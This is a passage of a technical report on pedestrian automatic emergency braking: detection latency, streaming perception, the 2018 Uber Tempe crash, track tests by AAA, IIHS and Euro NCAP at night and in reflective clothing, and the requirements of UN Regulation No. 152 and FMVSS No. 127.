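where *d* is the distance, *v* the car's speed and *t* the delay before the brakes take hold. For a car at 40 km/h with a delay of 0.4 seconds:

| Distance | Time to collision | Required deceleration |
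|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 2.7 s | 2.4 m/s² |
| 20 m | 1.8 s | 4.0 m/s² |
| 15 m | 1.4 s | 5.8 m/s² |
| 12 m | 1.1 s | 8.2 m/s² |
| 11.3 m | 1.0 s | 9.0 m/s² |

A threshold of 6 m/s² would leave the car about 3 m of margin at this speed and prevent braking for many false tracks. Kaul and colleagues use a version of this formula to rank errors by how much braking they would require. The non-existent object in their study never required more than 1.6 m/s², so a system with a 6 m/s² threshold would not have braked for it. Depending on the dataset and method, 65% to 93% of the errors they studied fell below their thresholds for a serious error.

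The system must also predict whether the pedestrian will be in the car's path when it arrives. The simplest prediction assumes a constant walking speed:

future sideways position = present sideways position + sideways speed × time to collision

If the estimate of walking speed is wrong by 0.3 m/s, the pedestrian's predicted position at impact is wrong by 0.6 m when predicted two seconds ahead and by 0.3 m when predicted one second ahead. The pedestrian may also change their mind. At 5 km/h, they are still 1.9 m outside the car's path two seconds before impact and can easily stop, but a second later they are only half a metre outside it. Waiting before braking therefore removes many false alarms.

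More elaborate models use posture, gaze and the surroundings to predict whether someone will cross. According to Takken and You, one recent model was right 89% and 93% of the time on two standard datasets. One of these has no night footage, and the other has three night clips out of 347. On the night recordings that Takken and You assembled, people judged 88% of cases correctly, ChatGPT 79% and Gemini 60%. These scores can't be compared with the daytime ones because the datasets differ too much. If even people misjudge about one night-time case in eight, such a prediction is a weak basis for full braking on its own.

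Systems also brake late because the driver may be about to act. To steer around a pedestrian, a driver has to move the car sideways by roughly 1.2 m, which takes about 0.7 seconds at any speed if the sideways acceleration is 5 m/s². To stop the car at 9 m/s², the brakes must take hold 0.6 seconds before the car would reach the pedestrian at 40 km/h, and 0.9 seconds before at 60 km/h. At 60 km/h, then, a system that waits until the driver can no longer steer clear will brake too late to stop in time.

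### Latency from exposure to brake pressure

Published measurements cover parts of the delay between light reaching the camera and full brake pressure. *Single-Eye View* (2026) reports 27 to 48 milliseconds for detection and tracking combined, across four trackers on a desktop graphics processor. *ADPerf* (2025) measured 8 milliseconds for detecting objects in camera images, 116 for detecting them in three dimensions with lidar (a laser scanner), and 4 for combining the results. Lidar detection took longer when there were more objects, so such software can be slower on a busy street.

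The table combines some of these measurements with values calculated for a camera that takes 20 images a second. Stellantis reports that braking force builds up gradually, and the brake figure is the equivalent delay.

| Stage | Delay |
|---|---|
| Average wait for the next image | 25 ms |
| Exposure at night | 30 ms |
| Detection and tracking | 27–48 ms |
| Combining with other sensors | 4 ms |
| Three more images for confirmation | 150 ms |
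| Build-up of brake force | 125 ms |
| Total | 361–382 ms |

Excluding the brakes, the total is 236 to 257 milliseconds, within the 210 to 340 that Stellantis gives for sensing and deciding. The total leaves out the time to read and transfer the image, and a car's processor may be slower than a desktop one. Confirmation takes longer than any other stage, so a faster detector alone would reduce the total only slightly. A higher image rate would shorten both the confirmation and the wait for the next image, provided the processor could handle the extra images and the camera had enough light for short exposures.

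### Streaming perception

Ordinary benchmarks compare a detector's boxes with the image it processed, however long the processing took. Meanwhile, the people have moved. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, someone walking across the road 11 m away moves about 25 pixels in the image in 200 milliseconds. If a 67-pixel-wide box fit them perfectly in the old image, its overlap with their new position is 0.45, which is too low to count as a match.

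*Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) proposed a test that accounts for the time a detector takes to process an image. Each time a new image arrives, the test compares the detector's most recent output with where the objects are at that moment. A slow detector scores worse because its output is out of date.

The test used street videos at 30 frames a second, with eight classes of object, including people. The table gives average precision, where higher is better.

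| Method | Time per image | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate detector, ordinary scoring | 700 ms | 38.0% |
| Accurate detector, streaming | 700 ms | 6.2% |
| Fast detector, streaming | 31 ms | 6.0% |
| Best compromise, streaming | 57 ms | 12.0% |
| With better scheduling | 57 ms | 13.0% |
| With tracking and forecasting, larger images | 93 ms | 17.8% |
| With unlimited processors | – | 20.3% |

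The fast detector kept up with the camera but worked on images shrunk to a fifth of their width, in which small objects disappeared. The scheduling improvement came from sometimes leaving the processor idle, because waiting for an image that is about to arrive can be better than starting on one that will soon be out of date.

Adding forecasting then raised average precision from 13.0% to 16.7% with the same detector. A Kalman filter predicted where each object would be at the time of the comparison and moved its box there. This took less than 2 milliseconds, including matching boxes between frames. With forecasting, a slower and more accurate detector became the better choice. Li and colleagues concluded that the remaining gap was fundamental and would persist on any hardware. Their simulation of unlimited processors does not quite support this, because it added processors of the same speed,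 whereas a faster processor would also shorten the delay for each image.

Later detectors process images faster than the camera supplies them. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) presents StreamYOLO, which learns to predict where objects will be in the next image instead of reporting where they were in the last. *Context-Aware Streaming Perception in Dynamic Environments* (2022) reports that the best balance of speed and accuracy depends on the scene, and presents a method that adjusts it while the system runs. *Bend the Clock* (2026) applies prediction to event cameras. Some benchmark scores still don't account for delay, including those of the widely used nuScenes, according to *SPARK* (2026).

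Forecasting helps most with people who keep walking at the same speed and in the same direction. It cannot compensate for delay when someone first appears from behind a van or suddenly steps off the kerb, because the earlier images show no movement to extrapolate.

### Radar with camera verification

A car with radar and a camera can brake when either sensor detects a pedestrian or only when both do. If each sensor independently misses 10% of pedestrians, braking on either detection misses 1% of them. Requiring both misses 19%, but it removes false alarms that only one sensor produces. Darkness affects the camera much more than the radar, but a parked van can hide a person from both, so their misses are not fully independent.

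Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan (2026), in *Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking*, built a system that requires evidence from both radar and camera, but the camera check is very simple. The radar finds an object and confirms it after three consecutive updates. The system then counts the edge pixels in the corresponding region of the camera image. If they make up at least 2.5% of the region, the system confirms an obstacle without identifying what it is. This camera check took 0.12 milliseconds per region on a laptop and needed no training.

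Researchers tested a collision-avoidance system on a golf cart in 36 staged scenarios at 20 to 30 km/h. In 33 of them, the cart was in danger of hitting a person, bicycle or other obstacle, and it braked every time. In the other three, objects stood near the cart but outside its path, and it braked each time as well.

The cart had no failures in 33 scenarios, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 9%, at 95% confidence. The braking rule was also very cautious, allowing braking up to 3.5 seconds before impact. At 30 km/h, the cart would then be 29 m away, while a car needs only about 7 m to stop from that speed on a dry road. Because the system considered only objects within 25 m, a cart at 30 km/h would brake for any accepted obstacle it was approaching. The tests therefore show that the cart could brake for obstacles, but not that it could tell when braking was necessary.

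The camera check let through many false targets. Of 317 regions that one of the researchers labelled by hand, it accepted 158 of the 159 that contained an obstacle, but also 80 of the 158 that did not. In the evening, only 27% of accepted regions contained an obstacle, compared with about 77% by day, because street lights and reflections create edges. A stricter threshold of 8% would have cut the false acceptances from 80 to 24 but missed 29 real obstacles instead of one. The camera also cannot detect a pedestrian the radar misses, since it examines only the regions the radar selects.

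### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, so it did not rely on cameras alone. The sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

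| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
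| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, Uber's software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It treated the woman as stationary or assumed she would travel along the lane like a vehicle, although she had been walking steadily across the road. A tracker that kept her positions when the label changed could have estimated her sideways speed seconds earlier. The car was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h), and Uber had limited its automatic braking to 7 m/s². Allowing for a delay of 0.4 seconds, the car could have stopped in time if the software had acted by about 1.8 seconds before impact, nearly four seconds after it first detected her.

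When the software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, it withheld braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because it was concerned about false alarms causing unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but the system did not alert her when the pause began. She had been looking down, toward where she had placed her phone, until about a second before impact. After the pause, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit. It was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the impact speed, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h). If it had braked fully at 9 m/s², starting 0.4 seconds after the software recognised the danger, it would have hit her at about 35 km/h.

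The Volvo's own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, was off because Uber's system disabled it during automated driving. Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. In 17 variations the car avoided her, because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h). The simulation assumed perfect sensors and detection at 50 m, about 2.5 seconds away at the car's speed before braking. She becomes visible in the recordings from Uber's forward cameras only about two seconds before impact, so the real warning might have come later.

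After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes. It also removed the rule against hard braking when a collision is unavoidable, and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on during tests.

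## Track tests with a dummy pedestrian

In a track test, a production car drives toward a dummy pedestrian while instruments record when the car warns, when it brakes and, if it hits the dummy, its speed at impact. This tests the whole system from camera to brakes, whereas an image benchmark tests only the detector. Published tests show that cars brake for pedestrians in the dark far more often than they did in 2019. Performance still differs greatly between car models, and some cars stop in one run but do nothing in the next.

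### How a test works

AAA's latest tests, published in October 2025, follow the usual procedure. The dummy has jointed limbs, is 180 cm tall and 51 cm wide, and represents an average man. It stands on a flat robotic platform that steers by satellite and adds about 8 cm to its height. The car transmits its position to the platform, which times its movement so that the car and the dummy reach the planned point of impact together.

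The dummy starts 4 m to the side of the car's centre line. It accelerates over the first metre and covers the remaining 3 m at 5 km/h, which takes 2.2 seconds. A car at 40 km/h travels 24 m in that time. If the car does not slow down, the middle of its bumper hits the dummy. A microphone records the warning, and a sensor on the brake pedal confirms that the driver did not brake.

AAA repeats a run if the car's speed is off by more than 1.6 km/h, its position by more than 30 cm or the dummy's speed by more than 0.4 km/h during the last five seconds. Euro NCAP, Europe's main consumer rating programme for new cars, sets stricter limits in its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026). The car may exceed the set speed by at most 1 km/h and stray at most 5 cm sideways, and the dummy's speed may vary by at most 0.2 km/h.

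The planned point of impact affects how hard a test is. To stop a car from 40 km/h, the system must act on an image taken about a second before impact. At that moment, a dummy due to hit the middle of the bumper is half a metre outside the car's path. A dummy due to hit a quarter of the way across is almost a metre outside, and it spends only 0.3 seconds in front of the car before impact, rather than 0.65.

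### Euro NCAP and IIHS scenarios

Euro NCAP tests at many more speeds than IIHS, and the two programmes light their night tests differently. The table compares Euro NCAP's 2026 rules with the current IIHS test, as described in IIHS's *Front crash prevention*.

| | Euro NCAP | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing | 10–60 km/h, day and night | 19 and 40 km/h, dark |
| Child from behind parked cars | 10–60 km/h, day and night | 19 and 40 km/h, daylight |
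| Adult in the lane, facing away | 10–80 km/h, day and night | 40 and 60 km/h, dark |
| Adult crossing as the car turns | 10–25 km/h, daylight | Not tested |
| Headlights for night crossings | Low beams | Low and high beams |

For night crossings, Euro NCAP's *Testing at low ambient light conditions* (2025) requires street lamps that give an average of about 19 lux on the car's path, or 25 lux when the dummy comes from the far side. These levels represent a main road in a town. Euro NCAP switches the lamps off only for tests in which the adult dummy walks along the lane. The car then uses its low beams unless it has automatic high beams as standard.

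#### Scoring

Euro NCAP divides each scenario into a grid of car speeds and impact points. In crossing tests, a car gets full marks for a cell if it avoids contact, and partial marks if it hits the dummy at a sufficiently reduced speed. A car that starts at 60 km/h gets 75% of the marks for an impact at up to 10 km/h, 50% at up to 20 km/h, 25% at up to 30 km/h, and none above that.

The manufacturer predicts the result for every cell, and the laboratory checks only three random cells from the standard part of each pedestrian scenario and two from an extended part. If a fifth of the predictions for the standard part were too optimistic, all three of its checks would still succeed about half the time. If a check fails, the manufacturer can pay for two more runs, and the car passes the check if both succeed. A car that matched its prediction in only half of its runs would therefore pass each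 check 63% of the time.

According to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*, crash avoidance is worth 100 points, including 10 for pedestrian tests and 60 for frontal collisions. The night tests carry about 3.4 of the 10 pedestrian points, so a car that does poorly in the dark loses few points. However, a car must at least warn or brake for a crossing adult at night, from 10 km/h upward, to be eligible for points.

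False alarms have little effect on the score. If a car slows by more than 35 km/h in a test, the manufacturer must submit evidence that its system rarely brakes without cause, and Euro NCAP may check this with scenarios where the car should not brake.

IIHS runs each test three times and awards points for the average reduction in speed. It gives more weight to the crossing scenarios because those crashes are the most common. At 60 km/h, a car also earns points for a warning at least 2.1 seconds before impact. IIHS adjusts the night score for cars that switch their high beams on automatically. IIHS (2026) requires at least an "acceptable" pedestrian rating for its Top Safety Pick award and a "good" one for Top Safety Pick+.

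### IIHS night ratings

IIHS added a night test in 2022, after crash records showed no benefit from pedestrian AEB on unlit roads at night. It issued separate night ratings only in 2022 and 2023, then combined them with the daylight ratings (IIHS, 2025), so no current IIHS rating measures night performance alone.

IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) gives the distribution on 30 August 2022 for 23 midsize cars, midsize SUVs and small pickups:

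| Night rating | Vehicles |
|---|---|
| Superior | 4 |
| Advanced | 7 |
| Basic | 8 |
| No credit | 4 |

In daylight, 19 of the same 23 vehicles earned one of the top two ratings. Three of the vehicles rated "basic" at night had radar but no camera, and IIHS calculated their ratings from daylight tests. Only the Nissan Pathfinder avoided the dummy in both night scenarios, at every speed and with both headlight settings. Most vehicles rated "advanced" avoided the crossing dummy with high beams but performed poorly with low beams.

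These ratings are four years old, and at least one car that performed poorly at night has since improved. The 2023 Mazda CX-5 did badly in the IIHS tests described below, but the redesigned 2026 model earned a "good" rating in the combined test, according to IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards*.

In *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin*, Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues (2024) examined a larger set of IIHS tests, with 5,894 runs by 212 vehicles from model years 2018 to 2023. On average, the cars responded later and slowed less at night with low beams than at night with high beams or by day. They left out runs in which the car did not brake automatically, so the results probably understate the effect of darkness.

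### AAA's night tests of 2019 and 2025

AAA tested the same four models in 2019 and 2025. The cars approached the crossing dummy at 40 km/h on low beams, with no street lighting. In 2019, each model made four runs. None of them warned or braked in any run, and all 16 runs ended in a collision at about full speed. In 2025, each model made five runs, and the cars avoided the dummy in 12 of the 20:

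| Car | Runs with warning and braking | Runs without impact | Distance when braking began | Impact speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 | 5 | 12.0–14.5 m | – |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 5 | 4 | 2.4–4.0 m | 14 km/h |
| Honda Accord (2024) | 3 | 2 | 5.9–9.9 m | 18, 40 and 40 km/h |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 4 | 1 | 7.0–8.9 m | 11, 21, 35 and 39 km/h |

The 95% confidence interval for 12 successes in 20 runs is 36% to 81%. This is too narrow for new cars in general because it treats the runs as independent, and runs of the same car tend to have similar results. Treating the sample as four cars, with avoidance rates of 100%, 80%, 40% and 20%, gives an interval that covers almost everything from 0 to 100%. The 60% figure therefore describes these four cars and is weak evidence about others.

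The improvement since 2019 is much more certain. If nothing had changed and the runs were independent, all 12 successes would fall in the 2025 tests by chance about 1 time in 10,000. Every model also did better than its predecessor.

#### The Camry and the Accord

The Camry began to brake at about 13 m in every night run and stopped 1.4 to 2.1 m short of the dummy. By day it braked at 12.0 to 12.7 m, so darkness made no visible difference to its braking.

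The Accord was just as consistent by day, with warnings at 17 to 18 m and braking at 11 to 12 m. At night, it did not respond in two runs, which suggests that the system did not recognise the dummy at all. In two others it warned at just under 11 m and stopped about a metre from the dummy. In the remaining run it started braking at 5.9 m, less than the 6.9 m a car needs to stop from 40 km/h, even at full braking force. The late warnings suggest that the system recognised the dummy later than by day.

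Five runs are too few to measure either car's reliability. The Camry's perfect result is compatible with a true avoidance rate as low as 55%, at 95% confidence.

In two runs, the Malibu began braking about 8.8 m from the dummy, but it stopped in one and hit the dummy at 35 km/h in the other. In the collision run, its average deceleration from that point was only about 1.6 m/s². The system may have lost track of the dummy or braked gently until it was too late, but AAA gives no cause.

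#### Why the Tesla braked so late

The Tesla warned early, at an average of 25.5 m from the dummy, but did not brake automatically until it was about 3 m away. A car at 40 km/h cannot stop in that distance. Dividing each distance by the time to collision gives a speed of 28 to 32 km/h when automatic braking began, so the car had already slowed by about 10 km/h.

AAA does not explain this for the night runs, but the cause was probably regenerative braking, in which an electric car's motor slows the car and charges the battery. This usually starts when the driver releases the accelerator. In AAA's tests, the driver held the accelerator steady until the warning, then released it within half a second. AAA measured a deceleration of 0.2 g from regenerative braking in the Tesla's daytime runs. At that rate, starting half a second after the warning, the car would have slowed to about 27 km/h by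 the time it was 3.2 m from the dummy. This is close to the observed speeds, which supports the explanation but does not confirm it.

In five daytime runs with the dummy in ordinary clothes, the Tesla warned every time but never applied its automatic brakes. It hit the dummy twice, at about 26 km/h, and missed it by 14 to 22 cm in the other three runs. AAA credits regenerative braking for the misses. But a car slowing at 0.2 g from 40 km/h needs over 31 m to stop, and the warnings came at 24 to 27 m, so the Tesla must still have been moving when it reached the dummy's path. It probably missed because it arrived later, which gave the dummy time to walk clear.

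The Tesla's four successes at night therefore depend partly on a driver who reacts to the warning. Without the Tesla, the night result is 8 successes in 15 runs. A distracted driver might keep pressing the accelerator, and AAA's runs cannot show whether the car would then have braked earlier. Euro NCAP largely avoids this problem in its automatic braking tests, because the driver or robot releases the accelerator only after the car has slowed by 5 km/h.

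### Reflective clothing and street lighting

Reflective clothing helps drivers see people at night, but it can stop a braking system from responding to them. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) tested three small SUVs from model year 2023 at IIHS. All three had cameras, and two also had radar. The cars approached a crossing dummy at 40 km/h, with the impact planned for a point a quarter of the way across the car's width.

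The dummy wore one of four outfits:

- black clothes
- white clothes
- black clothes with a reflective running jacket
- black clothes with reflective strips, 3 cm wide, on the limbs and major joints.

The strips follow a pattern that helps people recognise human movement in the dark. Average illuminance at the crossing was 0, 10 or 20 lux. Kidd and Spivey tested every combination of clothing and street lighting with low beams. They also tested black clothes without street lighting using high beams. They ran each condition up to three times from each side of the road, for a total of 167 runs.

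The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its runs, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%. The table shows how much of its speed each car lost before impact, on average, without street lighting. A value of 100% means the car stopped in time.

| Clothing and headlights | CR-V | CX-5 | Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, low beams | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Black, high beams | 40% | 68% | 100% |
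| Reflective jacket, low beams | 0% | 53% | 100% |
| Reflective strips, low beams | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 slowed for the dummy with the strips at any level of street lighting, although the CX-5 did slow when the dummy wore the same black clothes without them. The Forester's only collision was also with the dummy wearing the strips, at 10 lux.

Street lighting helped in some conditions. With the dummy in black, the CX-5 slowed by 31% at 10 lux and by 84% at 20 lux. With the dummy in white, more light made little difference to how much the CX-5 slowed. The CR-V began to respond at 10 lux, but only when the dummy wore black or white. Kidd and Spivey found no case in which more street lighting clearly made a system worse.

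Their brightest setting is close to Euro NCAP's 19 lux, although they measured the light 1.5 m above the road and Euro NCAP measures it at ground level. A car like the CX-5 could therefore do well in Euro NCAP's night crossing tests and still hit a person dressed in black on an unlit road.

#### AAA's high-visibility runs

AAA dressed its dummy in the fluorescent and reflective shirt and trousers that American road workers and emergency crews wear. The table gives the number of runs out of five in which each car avoided the dummy.

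| Car | Day, ordinary | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Tesla | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| All four | 18 | 19 | 12 | 13 |

At night, the total number of impacts hardly changed when the dummy wore high-visibility clothing, but the results for individual cars did. In every run with this clothing, the Accord hit the dummy at full speed without warning or braking. The Tesla avoided every impact, and the Malibu avoided two more than it had without the high-visibility clothing.

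With five runs per condition, some of these changes could be due to chance. The Accord responded in three of its ten night runs, all with ordinary clothing. If clothing had no effect, all three responses would occur with ordinary clothing about one time in twelve. The CR-V did not respond to either reflective outfit, and because both cars are Hondas of similar age, this makes chance a less likely explanation for the Accord's result. However, neither study establishes that the two cars use the same detector.

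#### Possible explanations

Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have detected the strips as separate pieces rather than as a complete human form. The CX-5's results fit this explanation, because the car did better with the jacket, which covers the upper body as a single area, than with plain black clothes. The CR-V's results fit less well, because the car did not respond to either the jacket or the strips.

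Overexposure is another possibility, because reflective material sends headlight beams back toward the car. A third possibility is that the systems recognize too narrow a range of pedestrian appearances. Kidd and Spivey point out that test dummies have to meet fixed requirements, which may encourage manufacturers to design their software around the dummies' appearance.

Neither study tested these explanations. Kidd and Spivey left open whether strips on fluorescent clothes would cause the same problem as strips on black ones. AAA's runs suggest that the answer depends on the car, but AAA recorded only how the cars behaved. An experiment could separate the effect of overexposure from that of a broken outline by varying the strips' brightness without moving them, then rearranging them at constant brightness.

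### Limits of track tests

Track tests have too few runs to measure rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that a car hits the dummy in less than 5% of runs, a tester would need 59 runs in a row without a collision. AAA made five runs in each condition, and IIHS makes three.

The dummies also represent few of the kinds of people a car will encounter. Euro NCAP uses adult and child dummies, but none that represent a wheelchair user or a person who has fallen. Its 2026 rules give credit for recognising people of different appearance, but manufacturers support this with their own data from public roads, not track tests. Under the protocol's formula, this credit is worth about 0.1 of the 100 points for crash avoidance, so the score gives manufacturers little reason to fix a problem with detecting people in reflective clothing.

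Manufacturers know the scenarios in advance, and the conditions are favourable. Euro NCAP tests on a dry track, in visibility of more than 1 km, and never drives directly toward a low sun. *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) adds some variety, including a dummy that starts closer to the road, a lamp post or bin beside its path, and a stationary car facing the test car with its headlights on. The laboratory checks the closer start as part of its random selection, but tests with street objects or oncoming headlights only if Euro NCAP asks for them. Fixed conditions make results comparable between cars, and more variety would require more runs.

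A system that reacts as if everyone near the road will cross also has an advantage in the usual scenarios, because the dummy always keeps walking. In AAA's night runs, the Tesla warned when the dummy was about 3 m from the car's centre line, and in some runs before the dummy had reached full walking speed. Warning this early could produce frequent false warnings on a real street.

Without the car's internal record of detections and tracks, an outside tester cannot tell which part of the system caused a collision on the track. When the Accord gave no warning, its detector may have missed the dummy, or its tracker may have failed to confirm it. The Tesla's daytime warnings show that it had found something ahead, so its failure to brake more likely came from a later decision, such as a rule that is cautious about braking.

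## What the law requires of pedestrian braking

A carmaker can sell a car that does badly in Euro NCAP or IIHS tests, but not one that fails a legal standard. Since July 2026, every new car in the European Union has had to brake automatically for pedestrians, although the legal test takes place only in daylight. The United States has adopted a stricter standard that includes unlit roads at night. Carmakers have until September 2029 to meet it, and in November 2026 NHTSA proposed extending the deadline to September 2031.

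### UN Regulation No. 152

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) made pedestrian AEB compulsory from 7 July 2024 for newly approved models and from 7 July 2026 for all new cars and light vans. The technical requirements are in *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020) from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules many countries outside the EU also apply.

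UNECE has tightened the regulation since it took effect in January 2020. The first series of amendments lowered the maximum speed at which a car may hit a pedestrian to match the limit for hitting another car, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The second series, now current, added a test with a bicycle in 2021. Its fourth supplement took effect on 26 September 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A sixth, which UNECE's expert group approved in January 2026, corrects errors in the text.

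In the pedestrian test, a dummy crosses the road at 5 km/h toward a point near the middle of the car's front. The system must work at car speeds from 20 to 60 km/h. On a dry road, a passenger car must avoid the dummy completely at speeds up to about 40 km/h. Above that, it may hit the dummy, but at no more than 25 km/h if it starts at 50 km/h, or 35 km/h if it starts at 60 km/h. According to IIHS, a pedestrian hit at 32 km/h has an 18% risk of serious injury and about a 1% risk of death.

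Allowing an impact at a reduced speed gives the system more time to decide whether to brake. A car at 60 km/h must act 22 m from the pedestrian to stop in time, but only 17 m away to slow to 35 km/h before impact. The system can therefore decide about 1.0 second before impact instead of 1.3, when it is easier to predict whether the pedestrian will step into the car's path.

#### Lighting and allowed failures

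The pedestrian test requires at least 2,000 lux of natural light, about the level on an overcast day, and the car may not drive toward a low sun. In other conditions, the system must not switch itself off or unreasonably change how it works, so a carmaker could no longer disable pedestrian detection in the dark, as Volvo did in 2010. But the regulation sets no maximum impact speed for those conditions, so a car that slows for very few dummies at night could still pass if it slows for all of them by day.

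GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for improvements to the AEBS Regulations* (2025) records Germany's September 2025 proposal that UNECE's expert group work on pedestrian braking at night. The proposal was based on research by Germany's federal highway research institute, and several delegations reacted positively. Such work usually takes years to become a binding requirement.

Laboratories test each combination of speed and load twice. If one run fails, they repeat it once, and the car passes that combination if it succeeds in two runs. Failures may not exceed 10% of all runs in the pedestrian category, and the manufacturer must investigate the cause of each failure.

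These rules make an inconsistent car much more likely to pass. Suppose a laboratory does 12 runs, covering three speeds at two loads, and a car has a 10% chance of failing each run, independently of the others. The car would pass all 12 runs only 28% of the time. If it were allowed one failure, followed by a successful repeat, it would pass the test 62% of the time.

#### False reactions

Regulation No. 152 sets no numerical limit on false braking. The manufacturer must explain how its system avoids unnecessary braking and provide evidence from simulations, track tests or road data. The regulation lists situations to cover, such as a curve with a stationary object behind the guard rail. This approach can cover more situations than a few track tests, but it relies heavily on evidence the manufacturer chooses. France submitted a paper on false activation to the expert group in September 2025,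 according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 152*, so the subject is still under discussion.

### The American voluntary commitment

No US law yet requires a new car to brake for pedestrians. Most new cars have emergency braking because 20 manufacturers promised in 2016 to install it on at least 95% of their light vehicles. IIHS and NHTSA negotiated the agreement. The manufacturers met its first target, for vehicles with a maximum loaded weight of up to 8,500 pounds (3,856 kg), several years ago. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have now met the second, for vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg).

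The commitment covers collisions with a vehicle ahead, has no pedestrian requirement, and sets a low standard. Systems are tested at 12 and 25 mph (19 and 40 km/h), and one qualifies if it slows the car by 10 mph (16 km/h) in either test or by 5 mph (8 km/h) in both. A qualifying car could still hit the one ahead at 15 mph (24 km/h) in the faster test. The forward collision warning must also meet some of NHTSA's timing requirements.

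IIHS adds that current systems can typically detect pedestrians too, and credits its pedestrian ratings for part of this progress. When NHTSA adopted its mandatory standard in 2024, it argued that voluntary measures were not enough. Most deaths happen at speeds above those the commitment covers, and pedestrian AEB protects someone other than the buyer. NHTSA therefore doubted that carmakers would adopt good pedestrian systems as quickly as they had adopted braking for vehicles ahead.

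### FMVSS No. 127

Congress ordered a braking standard in the 2021 infrastructure law. The law mentions collisions in general, and NHTSA decided to include pedestrians. The resulting standard, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, applies to cars, vans, pickups and other vehicles with a maximum loaded weight of 10,000 pounds or less. NHTSA published it in May 2024 and amended some details that November.

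According to NHTSA (2024), pedestrian braking and warnings must operate at any speed between 10 and 73 km/h. The track tests cover most of that range. The table shows the speeds for each scenario in km/h.

| Scenario | Daylight | Dark, low beams | Dark, high beams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult walking from the right, a quarter of the way across the car's front | 10–60 | – | – |
| Adult walking from the right, middle of the front | 10–60 | 10–60 | 10–60 |
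| Adult running from the left | 10–60 | – | – |
| Child running from behind parked cars | 10–50 | – | – |
| Adult standing in the lane | 10–55 | 10–55 | 10–55 |
| Adult walking along the lane, facing away | 10–65 | 10–65 | 10–65 |

The car must not touch the dummy in any of these tests. A car that slows down but still hits the dummy fails, and it gets no second attempt. The November 2024 amendment corrected the test with the hidden child, which had been harder for very narrow cars than NHTSA intended.

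In the dark tests, the surrounding light may not exceed 0.2 lux, roughly the light of a full moon, so almost all the light on the dummy comes from the headlights. At 60 km/h, the system must act when the dummy is still so far away that low beams light mainly its legs.

The system must also detect when something blocks its sensors badly enough that it no longer meets the standard, and light a warning lamp. Dirt or frost on the windscreen can block a camera in this way. Carmakers may not install a switch whose only purpose is to turn emergency braking off.

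#### False-activation tests

FMVSS No. 127 has two tests in which the car should not brake. In one, it drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate that reflects radar strongly, like those used to cover roadworks. In the other, it drives at the same speed between two parked cars. Automatic braking may not add more than 0.25 g of deceleration in either test.

Neither test includes a pedestrian, so a system that braked hard for everyone standing at the kerb could pass both. NHTSA could still investigate such a car for a defect after drivers complained, as it has with Honda's emergency braking, but by then the car would already be on the road.

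#### Estimated benefits and cost

NHTSA estimated in 2024 that the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year. Pedestrian braking accounts for 238 of the lives and 2,672 of the injuries, and braking for vehicles ahead accounts for the rest. The agency put the cost at about $354 million a year, or roughly $23 per new vehicle.

The 238 lives are about 3% of the 7,080 pedestrians killed in 2024. The share is small partly because the estimate counts only the improvement over systems that cars would have had anyway. The estimate also leaves out crashes the standard does not address, such as those at highway speed or with heavy trucks.

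The cost estimate is low because NHTSA expected most cars to need better software but no new sensors. If many carmakers had to add a radar or a thermal camera to pass the night tests, the cost would be much higher.

### Europe and the United States compared

| | UN Regulation No. 152 in the EU | FMVSS No. 127 |
|---|---|---|
| All new cars must comply | Since July 2026 | September 2029, with a proposed move to 2031 |
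| Speeds for a crossing adult | 20–60 km/h | 10–60 km/h |
| Permitted impact speed | 0 up to about 40 km/h, rising to 35 km/h at 60 km/h | 0 at all test speeds |
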